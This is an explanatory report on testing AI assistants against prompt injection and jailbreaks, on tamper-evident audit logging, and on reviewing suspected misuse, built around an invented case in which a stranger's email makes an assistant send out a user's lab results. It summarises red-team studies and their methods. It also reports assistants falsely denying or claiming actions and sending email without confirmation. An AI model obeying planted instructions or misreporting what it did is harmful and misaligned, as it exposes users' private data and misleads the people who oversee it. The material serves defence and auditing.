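A measured success rate is useful only if the test attacker tries about as hard as a real one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests fell far short of this. Most of the 12 published defences it examined had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

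Developers had usually tested those defences on a fixed collection of attacks written to defeat earlier systems, or with a general search program not adapted to the defence. A low success rate for the attacks in such a collection is evidence that the defence stops them, but an attacker who knows about the defence will write new ones.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to defeat it. They used programs that refined attacks over many rounds, much as SecPO's search does, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. One defence they tested marks trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the programs succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on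 the first defence and 178 on the second.

The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. Their results are strong evidence against any claim that these defences are unbreakable, but they do not show whether an attack would be worthwhile for a thief hoping to gain $200.

Newer defences, such as SecPO's training, do better against adaptive attackers. OpenAI now tests for jailbreaks with both fixed and adaptive attacks. In the fixed test, Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology requests, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models wrote the test prompts to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to refuse one attacker's prompts, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used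 in training.

In the adaptive test, the attacker holds a conversation with the model and changes strategy after each answer. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. This result is more convincing than its score on the fixed prompts because the attackers were quite unlike those in its training. Neither test included the detectors that protect the finished product, so jailbreaks would be harder for a real user than they were in these tests.

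OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests, including one on connectors, because recent models pass nearly every case in them. Scores that high leave little room to measure improvement in later models.

An assistant with a very low injection rate may still leak data often. In a separate test, OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With its usual rules on when to ask for confirmation, Astra improperly disclosed data in 4.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

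### Expert hours and dollars

Testers can also measure difficulty by the time or money it takes to find an attack that works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But experts took about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

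The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version AISI attacked, and the version people later used may have taken longer to jailbreak.

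Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a curious user but a minor one for a criminal group. The attacker also has to do the work only once, because anyone can reuse a jailbreak until the company blocks it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, so expert hours may become a less reliable measure of how hard an attack is.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Companies can evidently make jailbreaks much more expensive, but some had not done so by July.

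These figures all concern weapons and cyberattacks, for which companies such as OpenAI run extra monitors. A user who wants an assistant to exceed its limits on medical advice would probably need less time. The figures are only indirect evidence about the stranger's email, because jailbreaks and injections come from different people and face different defences.

Companies also report how much computing they use to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run these models. For Astra, one part of the search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. These numbers measure OpenAI's effort, but they don't measure how hard jailbreaks are to find unless OpenAI also publishes how many it found per hour of searching.

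The Astra search also shows how much results can depend on who does the testing. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a technique to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own search found new techniques that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company added defences against them. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. The outside firms were told which safeguard had blocked them, which is more than an ordinary attacker learns but less than OpenAI's testers knew. The stricter criteria for the outside firms' findings may also explain part of the difference.

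### An empty document store

Sometimes a test finds no successful attacks because the attack never reached the model. A clear example is Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026, posted in May and revised in October), which tested whether agents would save a planted instruction to memory and act on it in a later session by emailing a private document to an attacker.

The first test ran each of 21 model versions ten times. The agent had to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them. In a later session, the user asked the agent to draft a project email. None of the 210 runs leaked anything, which suggested that leading models resisted the attack.

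But the document store was empty, so the agents had never read the planted instruction. After Leong loaded the malicious document, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant leaked the private document in 1, 5 and 10 out of 10 runs. In the full test with a loaded store, 18 of 29 model versions leaked at least once. A test using the stranger's email could easily repeat this mistake if a spam filter removed the message before the assistant opened the mailbox, because the model would appear to resist an attack that never reached it.

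A fault in Leong's memory tool caused another false result. The tool had been discarding the planted instruction and saving only its title. In tests on the same day, GPT-5.1 leaked in none of 10 runs with the fault and in all 10 runs without it. Leong discarded the earlier results and repeated the loaded-store runs for all 29 versions in October.

The user's request also mattered. When Leong asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each leaked in none of their 40 runs, but they also sent almost no email, so they had little opportunity to leak by email. When Leong supplied the project news and asked the agents to send the message, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 of its runs, Haiku 4.5 in six and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear whether the news or the permission to send caused the increase.

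A control would have exposed the first two faults. Before trusting a result of zero leaks, testers can run the same attack on a system they know to be vulnerable. If that system doesn't leak either, the test is faulty. Leong used GPT-5.1 as the control for the later runs, and it leaked in all 20.

A small test cannot support a strong claim, even if the test is sound. Leong calculates that no leaks in 10 runs is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 28%, and no leaks in 40 runs with a rate of up to 9%. A tester would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.05% break-even point in the earlier example. Repeating one attack 6,000 times would not be enough, because every attempt would depend on the same wording. Leong's results come from one set of planted documents and simulated tools, so they are good evidence of how tests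 go wrong but do not estimate how often a commercial assistant would leak.

### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to work out from a test report who attacked what, how hard they tried, and whether the attack had a fair chance. The figures in this example are invented:

| What to state | Example for the stranger's email |
| --- | --- |
| Product, version, date and active defences | The consumer app as of December 1, with default permissions |
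| What counted as success | Any lab result or transaction reaching an address the user had not approved |
| The attacker's knowledge and budget | Knew the defences, could revise after each failure, and had 40 expert hours |
| Number of different attacks and attempts | 60 attacks, each tried 50 times |
| Success rate per attempt | 12 of 3,000, or 0.4% |
| Success rate over k attempts, with its uncertainty | 3 of the 60 attacks worked at least once in 50 attempts, or 5% (95% interval: 2% to 14%) |
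| Evidence that the attack could have worked | The assistant opened every email and could send mail, and 70% of attempts succeeded with the defences off |
| What each success exposed | One lab result in 11 cases, and ten years of results in one |
| Effect on honest users | The assistant completed 92% of ordinary mail tasks and sent results to the real cardiologist in 45 of 50 cases |

The company can give the wording of the attacks to an independent tester, who can repeat the test after each update and add new attacks aimed at whatever the company changed. The company does not need to publish the wording, since doing so would mainly help other attackers.

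## Recording access and attempted misuse

Attack success rates estimate how often a malicious email from a stranger would work on users in general, but a user whose lab results may have leaked needs to know what happened in a particular session. The provider can answer only if its software kept an audit log, a record of who or what accessed data or acted, when, and on whose instruction. The log has to resist tampering, and it should not give attackers another place to steal the lab results from.

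### What each entry needs

Suppose the assistant follows the stranger's email and opens the lab results. An invented entry for that step might look like this:

```
#4811   08:14:05
account:      A-2291
session:      S-77, phone, fingerprint at 08:02
tool call:    get_lab_results(from=2016, to=2026)
category:     lab results, 12 items (L-101 to L-112)
recipient:    none (results entered the context)
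context:      user request M-1; emails E-5524 to E-5530
permission:   Allow low-risk actions
detector:     not flagged
outcome:      12 items returned
```

Four seconds later the assistant tries to email the results out. The entry for that step has two possible endings:

| Field | Blocked | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account and session | A-2291, S-77 | A-2291, S-77 |
| Tool call | send_email | send_email |
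| Record category | Lab results, 12 items | Lab results, 12 items |
| Recipient | records@clinic-results.example, never used before | The same address |
| Context | M-1; E-5524 to E-5530; L-101 to L-112 | The same texts |
| Permission | Allow low-risk actions | Allow low-risk actions |
| Detector | Flagged: the user asked for a list, not for sharing | Not flagged |
| Outcome | Stopped before sending | Mail server accepted the message at 08:14:11 |

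The account number alone cannot distinguish the account holder from a partner who knows the passcode, but the session at least identifies the device and how someone unlocked it. The recorded permission has to be the one in force at the time, because defaults change, as ChatGPT's did between July and December. A reviewer who looked up the current setting could wrongly conclude that the user had chosen it on the day of the leak.

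The context field is the hardest to interpret. Software can record the texts the model received, including seven emails in this case, but not which of them caused the tool call. If the assistant labels data by source, as FIDES and CaMeL do, the log can also include the fact that the recipient's address came from E-5530. Without labels, a reviewer could replay the session several times with each email removed in turn to find out which removal stops the assistant from opening the lab results.

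The log should also include blocked attempts. Repeated attempts from one sender suggest that someone is revising an attack, and the same text in many accounts suggests a campaign. If the log also records the detector's version, a provider that discovers a missed attack can search for other messages the same version let through.

The software should write a log entry before a tool runs and add the outcome afterwards. If it wrote only at the end, a crash could leave no record of an email that had been sent. When the log is unavailable, it seems right for the software to refuse sensitive actions. This would occasionally delay a legitimate message, such as one to the user's cardiologist, but it would prevent an attacker who disabled the log from taking those actions unrecorded.

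### Why the assistant's own account is weak evidence

A worried user will probably first ask the assistant what it did. Check Point Research tried this in its "personal doctor" demonstration, while a name lookup was carrying data out. ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not sent the data anywhere and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

The model had no record of network traffic to consult. Its denial fit how ChatGPT is supposed to work, but it would probably have given the same answer whether or not data was leaving, so the denial was not evidence either way.

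Assistants can also report things that never happened. Practically Networked's *A user says Google Gemini lied about saving his medical data* reports one man's claim that Gemini told him it had "verified and locked" his medical data into memory when it had not saved the data. He reported this through Google's security programme, but Google treats false statements within a user's own session as product feedback rather than vulnerabilities. The article relies on one user's account, though this kind of error is familiar.

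The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log entries, and the model should have no way to change them. This takes some care when an agent can run commands. Agents like those that rewrote a file in the hotel tests by Baig and colleagues could alter a log on the same machine, even without trying to hide anything. The provider can still keep the model's explanation of an action if it stores the explanation separately and marks it as the model's claim.

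### Recording every outbound route

A log of tool calls would also have missed the leak that Check Point's researchers demonstrated, because it would have recorded that some code ran but not who received the data. The chat transcript would have missed it as well. When the researchers used the same channel to send commands into the container, the commands ran and the results went back to their server without appearing in the conversation.

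Only a network-level log would have captured these exchanges. It needs to cover every outbound route, including name lookups, image loads and ordinary web requests, and it should include attempts that the software blocked. Each entry also needs the session number. Otherwise the provider may learn that one of its containers contacted an unfamiliar server at 08:14, but not whose lab results were in the container.

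Every component that does work for a session has to receive and record the session number. In the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through Bing and background software, so both would have to record which Copilot session they were serving.

Some requests happen outside the provider's systems. If a messaging app fetches a preview of a link in the assistant's reply, the provider cannot record the request, but it can log the full address of any outside link in the reply.

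### Leak, stored copy or invention

Instinct is a personal assistant that people text to manage their inbox and book travel. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* records a report from Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, that the assistant summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account in August 2026. Vo said the connection was off but Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searching. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection, which supports her explanation, and nobody has confirmed that Instinct still had access to her Gmail account.

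From the chat window these possibilities look identical. An assistant that still has access, one that reads an old copy and one that makes up a plausible email can all produce the same summary. A complete log would separate them:

| Explanation | What the log would contain |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant still has access to the mailbox | A connector request after the disconnection, with a matching entry at Google |
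| It read a copy it had kept | A read from the assistant's own storage, and no connector request |
| It mixed up two accounts | A read of data whose owner is not the signed-in user |
| It invented the text | No read of anything that contains the text |

The last row depends on the log being complete. If the software doesn't record reads from a cache, a real leak looks the same as text the model invented. Even with a complete log, an auditor can't tell invented text from text the model memorised in training, because neither requires a read.

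This question was hard to settle in earlier disputes. A ChatGPT user suspected that the assistant had given her somebody else's prompt. The Daily Dot judged this very unlikely, partly because silence or unclear speech can make ChatGPT's transcription produce strange sentences, but noted that proof was difficult. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a WhatsApp user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. A log entry for each search and read would show whether the assistant had looked the number up, and where.

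In a second August complaint about Instinct, Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the assistant sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her first. A record of the permission in force and whether the software displayed a prompt would show whether Instinct ignored a setting or a setting she didn't know about allowed the email. Spear Street Technology, which runs Instinct, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

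### Making changes to the log detectable

*Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services, warns that hackers or malicious insiders can use unprotected logs to hide what they did. Restricting who can write to the log helps, but usually some administrator still can. A tamper-evident log lets somebody else detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

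The usual construction relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The software stores a hash with each entry, and calculates it from the entry and the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), e(i) )
```

Here e(i) is entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point. Suppose an employee wants to make the leak look smaller and changes 12 lab results to one. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), the chain looks like this:

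| Entry | Text after the edit | Hash in the log | Hash recalculated from the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opened email E-5530 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Opened **1** lab result (originally 12) | a94d | 03f8 |
| 3 | Sent email to a new address | 5b20 | e6c7 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3's hash depends on a94d.

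An employee who can edit the entries can probably edit the hashes too. They could replace a94d with 03f8 and 5b20 with e6c7, and the altered log would pass every check. So another party has to hold the latest hash. If an outside auditor received 5b20 before the edit, the auditor can detect the change because the log now ends in e6c7. Deleting entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that is otherwise valid, but the same comparison detects that too.

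The provider needs to send the auditor only a short hash of the log each time, not the entries. Entries written since the last hash was sent can still be changed, so a provider that sends it once a day gives an intruder up to a day to alter them undetected. Sending it every few minutes takes almost no extra computing or bandwidth. The provider could also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the user. Sending the hash to the user's phone as well would let the user and auditor detect this by comparing their latest hashes.

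Checking one entry in a simple chain means recalculating every later hash up to the one the auditor holds. For large logs, developers can arrange the hashes in a tree, so that proving an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes.

These measures don't ensure that an entry is accurate. If the software recorded the wrong recipient, or never recorded the name lookup, the chain preserves that mistake.

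### Why a hashed diagnosis is easy to guess

Hashing a diagnosis before logging it does little to keep it private. The provider may want to record which diagnosis left the assistant without writing it down, and a hash of "type 2 diabetes" looks like random characters. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, but a thief can hash every possible diagnosis and look for a match. The American list of diagnosis codes has roughly 70,000 entries, and a laptop can hash all of them in under a second. Social Security numbers have the same weakness, since they have nine digits and a thief can feasibly try all of the at most one billion possibilities.

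A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret:

```
tag = HMAC( key, record number + diagnosis )
```

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash function. A thief who has the log but not the key cannot test a guess about what a tag stands for. Including the record number gives patients with the same diagnosis different tags. Otherwise, someone could count the tags and assume that the most common one stood for a common condition such as high blood pressure.

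If the stranger later publishes what appears to be one of the user's results, a reviewer with the key can recalculate the tag and check whether the assistant sent that diagnosis, even though the log never contained it. But anybody who holds the key can also run through the list of diagnoses as before, so it should be on a different system from the log, under different staff.

The outside auditor's hash has a similar weakness. If an entry contained a diagnosis in plain text, an auditor who knew the rest of the entry could try each possible diagnosis until the chain's hash matched. Putting tags in the entries instead of diagnoses prevents this too.

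### A second copy of the records

A log containing every prompt, record and reply in full would be the most convenient for an investigator, but it would also be a second copy of the user's medical and financial information, often with weaker protection than the first. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives access to many companies' AI models, had left a storage bucket exposed. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, describes the database as unprotected on the open internet. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider took anything, but doing so would not have required tricking a model.

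Providers can reduce this risk in four main ways, each of which makes some investigations harder:

| Measure | What it limits | What an investigator may lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References in place of content | A thief gets record numbers and categories, but no results | The content, if the original has gone |
| Encryption | A thief needs the key as well as the log | Everything, if somebody loses the key |
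| Short retention | A thief gets only recent entries | Incidents that surface late |
| Split access | One dishonest employee cannot open the content alone | Time, because two people must take part |

Logging references to documents instead of their text gives the most protection for the least loss of information. The sample entries in OpenAI's log for business customers partly follow this approach. When an employee searches Google Drive, the response entry lists the titles and links of the documents found but not their text. However, the request entry contains the search itself, and a search such as "side effects of stopping lithium" could suggest that the employee takes lithium.

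Chat titles can also reveal private information. Meta's Muse put the titles of shared chats into the domain names of their web addresses, and some databases record past domain lookups. The security company Clarock used these databases to find more than 6,800 shared links, with titles such as "loan-application-draft", according to TWiT's *How Meta Muse's AI Assistant Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026). *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) points out that finding the chats took no hacking expertise. The network log described earlier would contain many such domain names, so it needs as much protection as the tool log.

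References also stop working when the original is deleted. A frightened user may well disconnect the hospital on the first day, and once OpenAI has deleted the synced records, the reference L-101 points to nothing, although a reviewer could still use a tag to check a suspected copy. The provider has more reason to keep the stranger's email in full, because it is the main evidence and usually contains little about the user. To avoid also storing the real cardiologist's letters, the provider could keep an email's text only when a detector or the user flags it. It should label the saved text as untrusted, since an assistant that later reads the log could otherwise follow the stranger's instructions again.

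How well encryption protects a log depends on who holds the key. OpenAI lets business customers manage their own master keys for data from connected apps. If consumers held the keys to their own logs, OpenAI's staff could not read an entry without the user's cooperation, but a user who lost the key would also lose the evidence in the logs.

The retention period is the hardest part of logging to set. OpenAI keeps its business log files for 30 days and tells customers who need more to download them continuously. Thirty days is too short for many incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two agent incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. ZombieAgent remained open for 81 days after Radware reported it, so a provider with a 30-day log could not check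 whether anyone had used the flaw at the start of that period. A poisoned memory can also be stored for a month before it does any harm.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep flagged text for a few months and log entries that contain only references and tags for a year or more. An old log can then still show that 12 lab results went to a certain address in March, but someone who steals it doesn't get the results themselves.

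Deleting a user's data must not break the chain. If the provider removes entry 2 at a user's request, every later hash fails, and a legitimate deletion looks like tampering. The provider can avoid this by encrypting the sensitive part of each entry with that user's key and calculating the chain from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable, but the chain remains valid.

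With split access, one group of staff can search the log entries and another controls the keys to their content, so a curious employee acting alone can't look up a neighbour. For the same reason, HHS tells healthcare organisations to strictly limit access to audit trails. Reading the log should also create an entry.

### What hospitals, businesses and consumers get

The HIPAA Security Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires American hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. HHS explains that the rule does not specify what information to collect or how often to review it, so each organisation decides based on its own risks. HHS's examples of such information include log-on attempts with the device and time, the records a user reads or edits, and the commands a user initiates.

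This would help only a little with the stranger's email. ChatGPT keeps a synced copy of the lab results, so the hospital's log would show only a routine transfer to ChatGPT, perhaps weeks before the attack. HIPAA seldom applies to the assistant itself. HHS plans to change the Security Rule but has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

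OpenAI's business customers get much more. Its Compliance Logs Platform exports conversation messages, sign-ins and calls to connected apps. The documented fields for app calls cover most of what an investigator of the stranger's email would want:

| What the investigator needs | What OpenAI's app entries contain |
| --- | --- |
| Account | The user's ID and email address |
| Session | A conversation ID, which may be empty for background tasks |
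| Tool call and recipient | The app's name and the request sent to it |
| Record category | No separate field, though the request or response may reveal it |
| Prompting text | No separate field, though the conversation ID leads to the messages |
| Permission and detector result | No documented field |
| Outcome | The app's response, in a second entry |

The empty conversation ID matters most for agents that work unprompted, because nobody was watching when they acted. OpenAI aims to deliver nearly all entries within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow to stop an email from being sent. A company that turns on the export after an incident gets no entries from before it was turned on.

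OpenAI does not change the files after writing them. A customer who downloads them can check for later changes by comparing that copy with OpenAI's, much as the auditor can with the hash.

Someone with a personal account has far less. OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode refers administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces to these records and mentions nothing comparable for individuals. A consumer has the chat history, which in the running example would contain a good summary of the morning's mail. The best evidence might be the connected mailbox's Sent folder, which neither the model nor OpenAI writes. Even that evidence would be missing if the data had left through an image or a name lookup, or if the assistant could delete sent mail.

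Providers could offer a user-visible access history, built from the same log but in ordinary language. Two invented lines:

```
Today 08:14   Opened 12 lab results while listing your new mail.
Today 08:14   Tried to email them to an address you have never used. Blocked.
```

The first line is useful even if the second never appears, because the user knows that listing mail doesn't require lab results. Ordinary software should produce this page from the log, for the same reasons the model should not write the log. The page should name categories, not results, so that someone who picks up an unlocked phone doesn't find a diagnosis.

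The access history would also help a user whose partner knows the passcode, since an entry showing that bank transactions were opened at 3 a.m. would suggest that someone else had looked at them. But the partner could read the same history and learn that the user had been viewing records from a particular clinic. If entries could be deleted, the user could remove the ones about the clinic, but the partner could also remove evidence of their own access. A provider could instead let people hide entries from the page while keeping them in the underlying log, and require a fresh identity check that doesn't rely on the passcode to restore them.

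## Reviewing suspected misuse and telling those affected

If the stranger's email succeeds, the log will record that 12 lab results went to an unfamiliar address, but that may be one of many millions of entries. Software therefore has to flag suspicious sessions and group those that seem related. Staff then work out which flags reflect real misuse, limit the damage, decide what to do about the account, notify the people affected and fix the weakness that allowed it. Most flags are false alarms, and even when one is correct, the account may belong to a victim, like the user in the running example.

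### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant handles one million sessions a day and 50 of them contain a real attempt to steal records. A detector catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions:

```
true alerts   = 50 × 0.9           = 45
false alerts  = 999,950 × 0.001    ≈ 1,000
share real    = 45 / 1,045         ≈ 4%
```

At ten minutes per alert, the provider would need about 22 full-time reviewers, and the equivalent of 21 of them would review only innocent sessions.

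This is a very good detector by ordinary standards. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* gives a rule of thumb that the percentage of real cases a test catches and the percentage of innocent cases it clears should add up to between 150% and 200%, and here they add up to 189.9%. However, most of the alerts are false because attacks are rare, which the rule doesn't take into account.

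Published results can mislead for the same reason. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated 500 sessions in which hospitals and clinics opened shared patient records, and made 99 of them suspicious. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their alerts were correct. That implies roughly 17 false alerts among the 401 ordinary sessions, or about 4.4%. At the same false-alert rate, a million sessions with 50 real attempts would produce about 44,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 900 would be real.

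### Adding a second signal

A reviewer can start with the alerts that show a second warning sign, such as a recipient the user has never written to. Suppose 80% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones show such a sign. That leaves 36 real alerts and 20 false ones, so 64% are real, and one person could review all 56 in a little over nine hours.

This works only if the second signal adds new information. If the detector already reacts to unfamiliar recipients, many of its false alerts will involve one. If 20% of false alerts did, instead of 2%, 200 false alerts would remain and only 15% of the remaining alerts would be real. A provider should measure how common the signal is among false alerts, because the figure for all sessions could be much lower.

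The second signal also sets aside nine real attempts, in addition to the five the detector missed. For example, an attacker who has broken into the clinic's mailbox would write from a familiar address. Reviewers should still check a random sample of the lower-priority alerts, and software can move an alert up the queue if more evidence appears.

### Grouping alerts, and what Clio misses

If one email sent to 30 users triggers 30 alerts, one reviewer can handle them as a single case. Software can easily group alerts that share a sender, a recipient or a piece of text, but an attacker can avoid an exact match by rewording each message.

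*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups conversations by meaning. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups those that are close together. Another model then writes a title and description for each group. In ordinary use, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts can therefore study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

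When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may view these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

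Clio can also show why a detector raises false alarms. Anthropic's detectors wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. Medical letters contain at least as much, so a health assistant's detectors could make the same mistake.

Clio is much less useful if the stranger writes to only one user. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and can miss a single case of extreme misuse. In the running example, the user asked for a list of new mail, so a summary of the request would probably group the session with many ordinary mail tasks. A search that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nobody lost data.

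The summaries can also be wrong. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The privacy protections can also fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio, that its summaries could leak medical details from synthetic chats.

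### What hospitals have learned

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for longer. They give many employees wide access to patient records, because denying access could delay urgent care, and look for misuse afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System recorded more than 4 million log entries in one week. Hospitals commonly examined such logs by hand, after a complaint or when the patient was famous.

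Fabbri and LeFevre built software that looks elsewhere in the hospital's database for a reason for each access. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record, and may explain why a nurse who works with him did too. The software explained over 94% of accesses, but at 4 million entries a week that could still leave up to 240,000 to check.

The same idea suits an AI assistant. A question about cholesterol explains why the assistant opened a cholesterol result, but a request to list new mail does not explain why it opened ten years of lab results.

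Another method is to flag unusual behaviour. Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy*, analysed 1,007,727 log entries from a specialist hospital in Liverpool. Their software scored each entry on how unusual its user, device, patient and type of activity were, then averaged the four scores. It flagged 145 entries over 18 months, or about two a week, few enough for a reviewer to check easily.

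Nobody had established which accesses were improper, so the study cannot show how many of the 145 were improper or how many cases the software missed. The top entry scored 13.3 for an unusual combination of screens but close to 1, the normal level, for the user, device and patient. An employee who opened a neighbour's record through the usual screens might not stand out. Boddy and colleagues stress that an unusual access is not necessarily malicious. They also say that the person whose privacy was violated is usually the one who detects the incident, which is a good reason to give users an access history and an easy way to report problems.

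The evidence about what to do after finding misuse is stronger. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who had opened records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning that night and did nothing about the other 225 during the trial. Only 2% of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40% of the others. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, although it also says the centre chose the warned employees at random. The difference is so large that the warning very probably helped, at least at this hospital.

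Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before. This exposes a weakness in Fabbri and LeFevre's method, which counts an employee's earlier access to a record as a possible explanation for opening it again. An employee's first improper access could therefore make later ones look legitimate.

An assistant provider could send similar warnings to its own staff. The warnings would not deter a stranger, who has no job or account to lose.

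### What reviewers may open

Reviewers need some access to private data, but they rarely need all of it. To confirm that the assistant sent out lab results, a reviewer does not have to know what the results were. A provider could give access in stages:

| Stage | What the reviewer can open | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check | Actions, record categories, number of items and recipient | An assigned alert |
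| Investigation | The user's request and the suspicious email | A stated reason linked to the case |
| Full access | Lab results, transactions or the whole conversation | The user's agreement, or a second employee's approval |
| Emergency | Whatever is needed to prevent serious harm | A written reason, automatic expiry and a review the next day |

If a flagged conversation suggests that a user is about to drug someone, waiting for a colleague's approval could be dangerous. The reviewer should be able to open the conversation immediately by giving a reason, with permission that expires automatically. Someone outside the review team should then check that reason against what the reviewer opened.

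The provider should also check its reviewers' own activity logs for misuse. An assigned case can serve as the explanation for each access, much as an appointment does in a hospital. If a reviewer opens a record without an assigned case, an immediate warning seems sensible, given Jiang and colleagues' results.

These rules should also cover contractors. OpenAI may use connected health data to prevent fraud and misuse, and it may disclose personal data to outside companies that provide services such as safety monitoring. Its notice does not explain what an individual reviewer can open. Christakis also warns that courts can demand stored conversations. A court has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. Reviewers should therefore avoid copying medical details into case notes, where the details could remain long after the user deletes the chat.

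### Containment before blame

Some containment should happen before a person reviews the alert. Software can hold an outgoing email or switch off the sending tool for that session, then undo this if the alert was false. In the example with a million sessions, this would inconvenience about 1,000 innocent users a day, perhaps by delaying a message to a doctor.

Once the data are safe, the reviewer has to find out who caused the attempt. These signs can help, though none is conclusive:

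| Evidence | The user attacked | A stranger hijacked the assistant | Someone else used the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the instruction | The user's own messages | An outside email, page or file | Messages typed into the account |
| Pattern | Repeated rewording after refusals | Possibly the same text in other accounts | An unfamiliar device, or activity at an unusual time |
| First response | Restrict the tool involved | Pause sending and remove the planted text | End all sessions and require a new sign-in |

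In the running example, the user asked only for a list of emails, and the instruction to send records came from an outside email, so the user should keep the account and get help. The provider should search other mailboxes for the same email and remove any memory it created.

An attacker practising on their own account can look like a victim, because the malicious instruction arrives by email in both cases. One email would not be enough to tell them apart, but a long series of slightly different emails, all sent to an account with made-up records, would suggest practice.

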